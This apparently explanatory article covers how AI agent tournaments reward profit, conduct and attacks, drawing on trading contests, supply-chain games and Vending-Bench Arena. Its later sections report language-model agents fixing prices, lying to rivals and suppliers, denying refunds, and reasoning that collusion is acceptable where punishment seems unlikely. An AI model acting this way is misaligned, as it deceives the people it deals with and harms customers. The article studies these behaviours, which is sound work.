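# Incentive design for tournaments of AI agents: rewards for profit, for specified behaviours and for attacks

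## What a tournament of AI agents rewards, and whom

In a tournament of AI agents, computer programs trade, negotiate, play games or attack other systems, and an organiser pays prizes according to the results. An agent here is a program that acts without a human choosing each move. Today it is usually a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more, with tools that let it place a bet or send an offer. The entrant is the person or team that builds or configures the agent and receives any prize.

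The format is older than language models. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and played the strategies against one another. Negotiation researchers have run the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) since 2010, and *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) sets out the rules of a recent round. Newer contests are open to almost anyone. The *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* offered $6,000 for agents that bargain, negotiate and persuade in live games against other agents and people. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company offered $300,000 when it relaunched a contest in breaking AI agents. dev.fun (2026), a company that runs public contests for agents, announced a $50,000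 Poker Arena and reported more than 30,000 registered agents, though nobody outside the company appears to have checked that figure.

### From the table to the payment

The rules of the Heads-Up Ladder, one of dev.fun's contests, are detailed enough for a reader to follow the contest from the first card to the payout. *The Sandbox* is dev.fun's guide for entrants.

The environment, the world in which the agent acts, is here two-player Texas Hold'em. Each agent's code runs in a fresh sandbox, a sealed-off computing space separate from its rival's. When no rival is free, the agent plays against a house program.

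On each turn, the agent chooses a legal poker move (fold, check, call, bet, raise or all-in) and must submit a written reason that refers to the hand in play. dev.fun rejects generic text, but the quality of the reason does not affect the score.

The score is the number that the organiser computes from what an agent did. Poker winnings depend heavily on the cards, so on the ladder dev.fun deals every deck twice with the seats swapped, and each agent plays both sides of the same deal. It compares the two agents' winnings over a block of hands and feeds the result into TrueSkill, a rating method that keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a measure of its uncertainty. The leaderboard uses the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. An agent with an estimate of 30 and a margin of 6 would therefore score 24 and rank below one with an estimate of 27 and a margin of 2, which would score 25.

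Other scores are much plainer. In a separate contest, which dev.fun's *The benchmark lane* describes, every agent plays the same reference program, and the score is

chips won ÷ hands played ÷ big blind × 100,

where the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets. An agent that wins 3,000 chips in 1,000 hands with a big blind of 10 scores 30. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes something plainer still: a language model runs a simulated vending business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end.

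The prize schedule turns scores into money. The ladder splits a $15,000 pool between two seasons and a final table, and pays more for higher ranks. Only agents that have played 20,000 hands can collect, which makes it harder for a newcomer to win a prize by luck. A schedule can also combine prizes for rank with a prize for reaching a set score. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, in which agents tackle the same game environments separately, guarantees $40,000, $15,000, $10,000, $5,000 and $5,000 to the top five, and offers a further $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%.

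dev.fun sends winnings to the entrant's external wallet rather than to the agent's wallet. Entrants must link an agent to their own X account before they can receive anything, and dev.fun denies payouts to coordinated agents from the same operator.

Entrants care about the prize minus the cost of winning it. Ladder entrants pay for their own model calls. If an agent makes four decisions a hand and each costs one cent (both figures are assumptions), reaching the 20,000-hand bar costs $800, for a chance at part of $15,000. dev.fun also accepts small Python programs that play from stored tables, which avoid this expense because they make no model calls. The bar is meant to reduce the effect of luck, but it also gives a modest advantage to agents that are cheap to run.

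The choice of prize schedule matters even when the scores stay the same. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, finish a trading tournament with profits of 120, 100 and 80, and the organiser has £1,000 to pay. Under winner-takes-all, A's entrant gets everything. Under proportional shares, each entrant's share of the £1,000 equals its agent's share of the total profit of 300.

| Agent | Profit | Winner-takes-all | Proportional shares |
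| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 | £1,000 | £400 |
| B | 100 | £0 | £333 |
| C | 80 | £0 | £267 |

A earned 20% more than B in both columns. That lead is worth £1,000 under one schedule and £67 under the other, so the schedule changes how much an agent gains from extra effort and from damaging a rival.

### Entrant, agent and field

A reward can affect the entrant's decisions, the agent's behaviour, and which designs survive among the entries. Distinguishing these effects matters because only the entrant receives the money.

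Entrants decide whether to take part, which model to use, what to tell it and how much computing time to buy. Cash can influence those decisions, but so can other rewards. ANAC pays for winners of its 2026 negotiation league to attend a conference. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) drew 253 participants from more than 50 countries by offering public recognition, access to a training programme and free admission to a summit. Someone who enters for reputation may work hard for a rank that carries no cash prize.

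An agent's language model computes its output from its parameters, the numbers set by training, and from the text it is given. Paying the entrant after the match changes neither. The model cannot spend the money, and it has no record of the payment in its next match unless someone adds that information to its text.

An entrant could promise its model money in the instructions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested this on five models with nine versions of the prompt, including some that promised a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars and some that made threats. The models answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each per version. Neither tips nor threats produced a meaningful overall improvement. On single questions, changing the wording raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points or lowered it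 by as much as 35, but the team found no way to predict which questions would be affected. The models are now old, and answering exam questions differs from playing against a rival, so the result does not settle how a current agent would react in a tournament. It is still evidence against the idea that promising a model more money makes it try harder.

The prize still affects the model's behaviour through what the entrant does to win it. The quickest way for an entrant to change that behaviour is to instruct the model. An instruction such as "fold to large bets from cautious opponents" changes the task itself, whereas "I will tip you $1,000" only adds a promise to it. dev.fun advises entrants to give an agent a paragraph of strategy instructions before it joins a game.

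In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues held, every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and entrants could change only the written prompt. The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value both sides created, the impression they left on the other side, and the number of turns they needed. Across about 120,000 negotiations, agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often. In negotiations over several issues, where the two sides can trade concessions, they also earned more points overall. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points. Entrants chose their own wording, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other respects. But because all the agents shared a model, the prompts are the natural explanation for lasting differences between them.

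Rewards can also shape an agent more deeply, through training. In reinforcement learning, software gives the agent a number after each attempt and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers also call this number a reward, though it need not involve money. What the agent learns depends on the conditions in which it received these rewards. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiator trained only in isolated negotiations, whose rate of successful matches collapsed once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. The same design, trained against rivals, avoided that collapse but still did badly because the input values it received in the tournament did not match those it had seen in training. An entrant can therefore want what the organiser pays for and still train an agent to do something else.

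Entrants drop designs that lose and copy designs that win, so selection shifts the mix of agents in the field even if no single agent changes. Some organisers deliberately speed this up. On dev.fun's ladder, the current top agent becomes the next standard opponent in practice mode. ANAC requires entrants to submit their source code and includes it in a public package for later use. ARC Prize pays milestone prizes of up to $25,000 to entrants who publish their solutions.

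Selection favours good designs only if the ranking reflects more than luck. Vaccaro and colleagues checked this before their final round by simulating the competition 1,000 times with different numbers of negotiations per agent. Between 100 and 200 were typically enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time, and they chose 200. With far fewer, later entrants would have been copying prompts that had won by luck.

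### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

Organisers can pay only for what they can observe, which is rarely exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. For example, dev.fun promotes Poker Arena as a test of how agents reason, but its ladder rewards rank, which comes from winning chips. A program that looks up its moves in a stored table could climb the ladder without doing anything most people would call reasoning. The compulsory written reasons do not prevent this, since an entrant could have the table pick the move and a language model write a plausible explanation afterwards.

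The problem's best-known name comes from Kerr (1975), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. In the updated version, Kerr (1995) begins by observing that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". The remark about pretending fits the poker explanations rather well.

Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then make sense. A tournament organiser may be in that position, wanting entrants to compete both hard and fairly. ANAC pays for the score and relies on its board to enforce fairness; the board can disqualify anyone who exploits bugs or otherwise violates the spirit of fair play. This seems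 sensible as long as the board can detect the violations.

Goodhart's law is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975. The law covers measures that worked until somebody attached a reward to them, whereas in Kerr's cases the organiser rewards the wrong thing from the start. Winnings against dev.fun's fixed reference program are probably a fair guide to poker skill when no prize depends on them. Once a prize does, entrants do better to study that program and tune their agents to its mistakes, and the winnings become a worse guide to how those agents would play against other opponents.

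### What the other entrants do

A competitor's best strategy under a reward rule usually depends on what the other competitors do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each competitor, in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Take two selling agents that each choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns 50. If both choose low, each earns 30. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 70 and the dearer one 10. Whatever the rival does, the low price pays better: 70 instead of 50 against a high price, 30 instead of 10 against a low one. So both choose low and earn 30, although both would earn more if they could hold to the high price. An equilibrium is a stable outcome, and it need not be a good one for the competitors or for the organiser. (In this case customers are better off with it, and two agents that managed to keep prices high would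 be colluding.)

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play does not lose to anyone on average over both seats, but it also does not win as much as possible from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even against a player who always picks rock. Always picking paper would beat that player every round, but would lose every round to a player who always picks scissors.

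Safe play is attractive when the organiser counts only whether an agent beats each opponent, but an agent has more reason to look for weak entrants when the organiser adds up total winnings. The University of Alberta lists separate "Equilibrium" and "Bankroll" events in its results from a 2007 contest of fixed-bet poker programs. Two of the university's own programs won them, Hyperborean07 the first and Qeqbot the second. One result from each event proves little, but different winners are what one would expect if the events favoured different play.

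Entrants in a real tournament may never settle into an equilibrium, because they guess at one another's designs and revise their own. According to dev.fun, a common reason an agent's win rate falls is that its opponents have adapted.

### Profit, conduct and attacks

Tournament rules differ most in whether they reward profit, conduct or attacks. ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* rewards the profit an agent earns by running a simulated factory and negotiating every purchase and sale. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* rewarded conduct, calling for language-model agents that reach their own goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* rewarded attacks, offering $171,800 in 2025 for making anonymous AI agents fail, with government experts as judges.

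A single tournament can mix these rewards. ANAC's 2026 negotiation league scores each agent by adding its gain from the deal, on a scale where the best possible outcome counts as 1, to its share of one extra point. The agent that estimates the other's preferences more accurately gets the larger share, so misleading the opponent can be worth as much as a good bargain. The *Scaling Trust* programme, run by the British research funding agency ARIA, also aims to develop agents that can negotiate securely on people's behalf. ARIA expects the programme's testing ground, the Scaling Trust Arena, to go live in early 2027.

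## Profit as the score in software trading and supply-chain tournaments

An organiser who scores agents on profit does not have to define good trading. The entrants look for whatever earns the most under the market's rules, and sometimes they find strategies the organiser never intended. Two early tournaments are especially well documented, and in both the most profitable strategy depended on what the other entrants had built.

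### The Santa Fe double auction

In 1989 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, invited economists, computer scientists, students and professional traders to write programs for a simulated market. The manual for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), cites Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma contest as part of the inspiration. The organisers offered $10,000, which they would divide in proportion to trading profit.

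In a double auction, buyers and sellers call out prices, and a trade happens when a buyer or seller accepts a price from the other side. The goods here were fictional tokens. The organisers gave each buyer a private value for every token, and the buyer's profit was that value minus the price. Each seller had a private cost for every token, and the seller's profit was the price minus that cost.

Trading alternated between bid-offer steps and buy-sell steps. In a bid-offer step, each buyer could bid more than the current best bid and each seller could ask less than the current best offer. Everyone then saw all the prices and who had named them. In a buy-sell step, the holder of the best bid could accept the best offer, and the holder of the best offer could accept the best bid. If both tried at once, a random draw decided which of the two prices applied. After a trade, both prices disappeared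 and the bidding started afresh.

The manual follows one market with three buyers and three sellers through its first six rounds of these steps:

| Round | Best bid | Best offer | Trade at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75 | 410 | none |
| 2 | 130 | 330 | none |
| 3 | 175 | 250 | 175 |
| 4 | 80 | 250 | none |
| 5 | 125 | 225 | none |
| 6 | 180 | 200 | 200 |

In round 3 a seller with a cost of 100 accepted a bid of 175 and made 75. She might have done better to wait, since she would have made 150 if the buyer had accepted her offer of 250. The organisers warned that beginners often trade as soon as they see a reasonable profit, even though waiting could earn them more.

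Suppose another buyer values a token at 300 and stays silent until round 6, by which time the sellers have undercut one another from 250 to 200. The silent buyer then bids 190, which beats the 180 in the table and gives it the right to accept the offer of 200, for a profit of 100. A buyer with the same value who had accepted the offer of 250 in round 3 would have made 50. The silent buyer makes more because it waited while the other traders brought the price down.

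The Santa Fe Institute had already pointed out this possibility. Its manual suggests that a trader might "hang behind" the leaders until a trade seems close and then jump in, but adds that this takes good knowledge of how the others are likely to behave.

The economist Todd Kaplan won with a program built on roughly this idea. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared 30 programs from tournaments in 1990 and 1991. A simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that forecast prices statistically, calculated optimal bids or learned from experience. It also did well across a wide range of market conditions, so a lucky draw of tokens probably doesn't explain its success.

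The market as a whole also worked well. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) found that allocative efficiency in the Santa Fe markets, the total profit that all traders earned divided by the most they could have earned together, was typically close to 100%. Suppose two buyers value a token at 300 and 240, and two sellers have costs of 100 and 160. The most they can earn together is 540 − 260 = 280. If only the first buyer and the first seller trade, they earn 200, and efficiency is 200 ÷ 280, or 71%. The study also found that prices typically settled near the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want exactly as many tokens as sellers will supply.

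However, high efficiency is weak evidence that the individual programs were clever. *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions* (Posada and López-Paredes, 2008) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which traders named random prices, within limits that kept them from trading at a loss. Those markets also came close to 100% efficiency. Random traders do badly against smarter ones, so skill affects who gets the profit much more than it affects the total profit.

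Luck affects it as well, because a trader who happens to receive valuable tokens can earn more with the same skill. The people behind the Santa Fe contest corrected for this in a follow-up market, the Arizona Token Exchange, where human traders would play against the programs for cash from January 1993. Ed (1992), in *'token exchange' market in Arizona*, passed on the announcement. The organisers divided each trader's profit by what that trader would have earned if every trade had happened at the equilibrium level, expressed the result as a percentage called EFF, and paid

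payment = a + b × (EFF − 100),

where a is a fixed fee and b is the bonus or penalty for each percentage point. Say a is $5 and b is 10 cents. A trader who earns 240 where equilibrium trading would have given 200 has an EFF of 120 and receives $7. A trader who earns 540 where equilibrium trading would have given 600 has an EFF of 90 and receives $4. Raw profit would have put them the other way round. The formula removes the luck of the tokens but leaves in the effect of the opponents, and the organisers planned to tell traders, in most sessions, which programs they were up against.

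### When too many programs wait

Posada and López-Paredes call Kaplan's strategy parasitic because it waits for other traders' prices and so depends on them to name some. They simulated markets that mixed a version of it with two other strategies, one that adjusts its prices by a simple form of learning and one that calculates which order has the highest expected profit. Their Kaplan agents only accepted prices named by others. The Santa Fe rules were stricter, since a waiting buyer had to outbid any standing bid before accepting an offer. The Kaplan agents can earn more than both of the other types, but if every agent adopts the strategy, nobody trades. In mixed markets, efficiency depended on the proportions of the three strategies on each side of the market.

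A small invented example shows why the strategy spreads and where it stops. Suppose traders meet in pairs, and each pair can make 100 by trading. Two traders who both name prices get 50 each. A trader who waits gets 70 from one who names prices and leaves that trader 30. Two traders who both wait get nothing. If w is the fraction of the field that waits, the average profits are

waiting: 70 × (1 − w)

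naming prices: 50 × (1 − w) + 30 × w

| Share of field that waits | Profit from waiting | Profit from naming prices | Market efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 70 | 50 | 100% |
| 10% | 63 | 48 | 99% |
| 40% | 42 | 42 | 84% |
| 70% | 21 | 36 | 51% |

When few programs wait, waiting earns far more than naming prices, so an entrant who reads the results table has good reason to copy it. Once 40% of the field waits, nobody gains by switching, although everyone earns less than the 50 they would get if they all named prices. An organiser who ran the contest with 10% of the field waiting and again with 70% would rank a waiting program and a price-naming program in opposite orders.

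How entrants choose their strategies may matter too. Posada and López-Paredes also let their agents choose among the three strategies by imitating others or by relying on their own past results. The agents that relied on their own results produced more efficient markets, and prices always settled at the equilibrium level. These simulated agents had only three strategies to choose from, whereas a human entrant can write a new one. Still, the results are a reason for some caution about assuming that publishing a contest's winning code will improve the next round of entries.

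### The rush for half-price components

The Trading Agent Competition, an annual research contest, introduced a supply-chain game in 2003. Six agents ran rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days, with 15 seconds to make each day's decisions. They bought processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembled 16 models of PC and bid for customers' orders. Each agent's score was its total profit at the end, with leftover stock valued at zero.

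The suppliers were simple programs that followed a fixed pricing rule:

price = base price × (1 − ½ × free capacity ÷ normal capacity),

where both capacities cover the days up to the requested delivery date. A supplier could make 500 units of a component a day. For delivery in 20 days its normal capacity was therefore 10,000 units. If the base price is $100 and nobody has ordered anything, the price is $50. Once other agents have reserved 6,000 of those units, only 40% of the capacity is free and the price is $80.

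On the first day no agent had ordered anything, so every component sold for half its base price, and prices could never fall lower. The most a customer would pay for a PC was between 75% and 125% of the combined base price of its parts. If those base prices added up to $1,000, the parts cost $500 on the first day, and the customer's maximum price for the PC was between $750 and $1,250. Buying early looked like a sure profit unless the manufacturers flooded the market.

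Flooding was a danger, however, because agents had to place these orders before they knew how many PCs customers would want. Demand could start anywhere from 80 to 320 customer requests a day and then drifted. In a slump, an agent that had already paid for a year's components could do little except cut its prices, and its rivals, which also had full warehouses, would cut theirs too. Large early orders also used up the suppliers' capacity and raised prices for later buyers, which gave the remaining agents a stronger reason to order early.

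*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes how the practice of buying everything on day one spread. Their University of Michigan team, which built Deep Maize, one of the 20 entries, had noticed the opportunity in the rules. Deep Maize was good at forecasting demand and adjusting to it, but that skill would be of little use if everyone bought on day one, so the team held back in the preliminary rounds to avoid giving others the idea.

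Other teams thought of large first-day orders anyway. The University of Texas agent, TacTex, asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component in its first qualifying game. More agents did the same in the next round, and their orders grew. Nobody mentioned the tactic on the competition's message boards, perhaps because nobody wanted to alert a rival. By the last preliminary round, every agent that finished above Deep Maize was placing large first-day orders.

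### Deep Maize's blocking order

The Michigan team responded by requesting even more, with no intention of buying most of it. On the first day, Deep Maize would ask each supplier for 85,000 units of each component it made, for delivery by day 30. That was 170 days of production, so no supplier could deliver it on time. The supplier's program would make two offers, one for whatever it could deliver by day 30 and one for the full quantity at a later date, and it would reserve the capacity for both. Any agent whose request was processed later that day would find that the supplier had no capacity left for most of the game. Deep Maize would then accept the smaller delivery, at most 14,000 units, and reject the other offer, which made the capacity available again from the following day.

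The game's designers had foreseen this trick. Under their rules, an agent that refused offers lost priority with that supplier in later rounds of requests. The Michigan team decided the penalty was worth accepting, since its rivals did most of their buying on day one and priority on later days might not matter much. The penalty might well have deterred the team if its rivals had bought steadily throughout the game.

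Deep Maize got through the first semifinal without the blocking order and used it from the second semifinal on. During the first game in which it did so, someone wrote in the competition's chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?" Estelle and colleagues report the averages below. The component figures are the six agents' combined first-day orders per supplier and component.

| Heat | Deep Maize | First-day orders | Profit per agent |
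| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First semifinal, heat 1 | absent | 59,390 | $2.97m |
| First semifinal, heat 2 | present, not blocking | 46,989 | −$3.05m |
| Second semifinal, heat 1 | blocking | 27,377 | $7.02m |
| Second semifinal, heat 2 | absent | 70,744 | −$17.51m |
| Final | blocking | 27,172 | $4.05m |

In the second semifinal, early orders in the heat with blocking were less than half those in the other heat. The agents in the heat with blocking, including Deep Maize, made a profit on average, although some lost money. All six agents in the other heat lost money. Deep Maize's presence alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because in the first semifinal profits were lower in the heat where it played without blocking.

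The heats contained different agents, though, and customer demand varied from game to game. Across all the semifinal and final games, the average was a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it, a difference the team calls only marginally significant. Adjusting for demand changed these averages to a profit of $5.20 million and a loss of $1.41 million. Blocking helped most when demand was low. It seems to have hurt in the games with the highest demand, as one would expect, because a large stock of cheap parts was an advantage in those games.

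The team then ran controlled simulations, with at least 30 games for each combination of strategies. All the agents were versions of Deep Maize that differed only in how they bought on the first day. Without a blocker, each additional agent that placed large early orders reduced the group's total profit by about $20.9 million. Yet in the stable outcome, four of the six agents placed them. In the equilibrium where all six chose at random with the same odds, each agent ordered early 82% of the time and lost an average of $9.59 million. The selling agents' price war in the previous section followed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

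With a blocker in the game, the other agents' average profit in equilibrium rose to between $5.92 million and $7.01 million, and it hardly mattered whether they tried to order early. Blocking was meant to keep rivals from getting what they wanted, but it left them better off. An agent seeking only its own profit also had reason to block. When all six agents could choose freely, every stable outcome the team found with fixed strategies included between one and three blockers. The simulations are weaker evidence about agents with a different design, since everything except the first-day orders came from Deep Maize.

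TacTex's results show how much an agent's profit can depend on its opponents. It led the last preliminary round with an average of $32.97 million a game, lost $15.54 million a game in the second-semifinal heat that had no blocker, and made $5.02 million a game in the final. Teams could change their code between rounds, so the opponents may not explain the whole difference. RedAgent, from McGill University, won the final with $11.61 million, ahead of Deep Maize with $9.47 million. RedAgent had relied less on first-day orders and kept buying throughout the game, so it could recover when its early requests failed.

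Afterwards, most people involved considered the suppliers' pricing rule a design flaw, and the organisers substantially revised it for 2004. Profit was a sensible enough score, since it is what a manufacturer wants. But the pricing rule made one decision on the first day so valuable that the tournament partly stopped testing how well agents managed a supply chain under changing conditions, which was its purpose.

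### Factories in ANAC's league

In ANAC's Supply Chain Management League, a factory's supplier or customer may be another entrant's agent, so the profit from a deal depends on how the other side negotiates as well as on the market.

The latest run listed in ANAC's *Tournament 19206 Results*, for the league's standard track, had 22 entries and 4,620 simulations. Each agent's score was its average result over 420 simulations. These numbers fit a schedule in which every pair of entries met 20 times, since 22 entries form 231 pairs. Under such a schedule, a new entrant changes every other agent's average, and it can change their order if some agents do better against it than others.

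HorizonAwareAgent came first with 8,798 points and SBD came second with 8,553. The winner's results in single simulations ranged from −6,309 to 16,618. With a spread that wide, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 245 points, even over 420 simulations. HorizonAwareAgent also won six of the seven previous runs, which is better evidence that it was the stronger agent.

BalancedGreedyStdAgent had far less stable results. It finished last in one run with 4,245 points and tenth in the next with 9,155. Both runs had the same 22 agents with the same version numbers, so changes to its code or its opponents can't explain the jump. ANAC had increased the number of market configurations from five to eight between the runs, and the new markets probably suited the agent better. A profit score therefore depends on the markets as well as the entrants, and an organiser who wants a general ranking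 has to vary both.

In the league's one-shot track, factories cannot carry stock from one day to the next, which removes most of the long-term planning. Scores are much closer together than in the standard track. In the latest run in ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results*, LatticeOneshotAgent finished first in the one-shot track, 239 points ahead of the agent in twelfth, while the gap between the same places in the standard track was 914 points. An entry called CodexAgent came eighth in the one-shot track but its counterpart came last in the standard track, so skill at negotiating a single day's deals evidently does not guarantee skill at running a factory over many days.

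ANAC has also run a collusion track, in which several copies of one entrant's agent could operate factories in the same simulation and work together. In an ordinary track, or any other contest that ranks individual agents, entries that secretly helped each other would distort the ranking. Suppose two allied factories would each earn 100 on their own, and the best rival earns 110. One ally sells its products to the other at a very low price, so that they finish with 50 and 150. The second factory now ranks first, although the pair's combined profit has not increased.

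A separate track lets organisers study cooperation openly, but what it rewards depends on how they combine the allies' scores. If they count only the best factory, the allies win by using the giveaway price. If they average the two, the allies still score 100 and the transfer gains them nothing. To raise their score, they have to earn more as a pair, either by planning production together or by taking profit from everyone else, such as by buying up a scarce input and reselling it at a high price.

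## Profit as the score for language-model agents

The Santa Fe traders and the 2003 supply-chain agents followed strategies that people had written in advance. A language-model agent more often receives a goal in ordinary words and works out a strategy as it goes. It can also write to its rivals, so it can propose a price agreement or lie.

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has published an unusually detailed record of what such agents do when profit is their only score. Its first simulation, of a vending business, mostly tested whether a model could keep running the business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that failed because it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or fell into loops of irrelevant text from which it rarely recovered. Later models ran the business much better, and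 Andon Labs began to report how they made their money.

### A year with a vending machine

In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by e-mail, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers can demand a refund at any time. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

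The prompt, which Andon Labs publishes, tells the agent it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. V2 Radio's news report *Claude Opus 4.6* also quotes an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

In the Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail one another, trade goods and send payments. They may cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance.

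Nobody wins money in the Arena. Andon Labs chooses the models and writes the instructions, so there are no entrants who set up agents to compete for a high score. The companies that make the models get publicity from a high ranking, and at least one chief executive has used it. For the agent, the "reward" is a sentence in its prompt, and the effect of that sentence depends on how training has taught the agent to respond to such sentences.

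### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, averaged just over $8,000 when it ran a vending machine alone. Google's Gemini 3 made $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made $3,591. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 arranged a price agreement with its rivals, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals desperate for stock.

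These are different kinds of conduct, but a dollar from any of them counts the same in the final balance. Charging a lot for scarce chocolate is ordinary trade. The denial was a lie, and competing shops that agreed on the price of water would be breaking US law.

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the result on X and said that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman had an interest in saying so, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports his claim about GPT-5.5, reporting that the prices the model cited to suppliers matched reality.

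Opus 4.7 earned an average of $10,937 when each model ran a machine alone, compared with $7,524 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 earned more when they shared a location. A solo score is therefore a poor predictor of who will win a tournament, just as a trading program's success among one group of competitors was a poor predictor of its success among another.

The next Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, still fixed prices in May, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs found no sign of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had reported in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The full title of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) includes the phrase "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", which could lead a reader to conclude that honesty had reduced the model's profits.

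Opus 4.8's failures had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept pricing a Coke well above its rivals even after sales stopped. A lower setting for reasoning effort improved its results considerably. Andon Labs suspects that at the highest setting the model filled its working memory with its own reasoning, had to compress its records more often, and so forgot things.

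Opus 4.8's stated reasons for behaving well are more worrying than its losses. In one game, it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion and noted that the rules did not forbid price coordination. It then accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. On another occasion it declined a similar deal as risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude, citing integrity. If these stated reasons drive the model's behaviour, an agent like Opus 4.8 will behave well only where it expects punishment for behaving badly.

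Claude Fable 5 then played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June. Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel, and it finished behind both others. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of e-mails, Fable 5's rate of e-mails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8, so the volume of e-mail explains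 only part of the difference.

Fable 5 wrote in one game that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that game it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily an act could be detected than on how much harm it would do.

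### The $2.15 truce

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. TechFeed reported final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

News reports often quote a different figure for Opus 5, $11,182, which is its average from the solo test. It came first in that test, where it had no rivals to collude with. It did collude in the Arena but came second there, so some reports are wrong to say that it won by colluding.

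Inc. Russia describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price agreement, asking the others not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, at a wholesale price of $1.50. Once they had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched that price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

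One cent can matter this much because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose they buy 30 bottles a day in total and divide themselves equally among the three machines when prices are equal. (The 30 bottles are an assumption, and so is the price war in the last row.)

| Prices | Sol's profit per day |
| --- | --- |
| All three charge $2.15 | 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 |
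| All three charge $2.14 | 10 × $0.64 = $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.60 | 10 × $0.10 = $1.00 |

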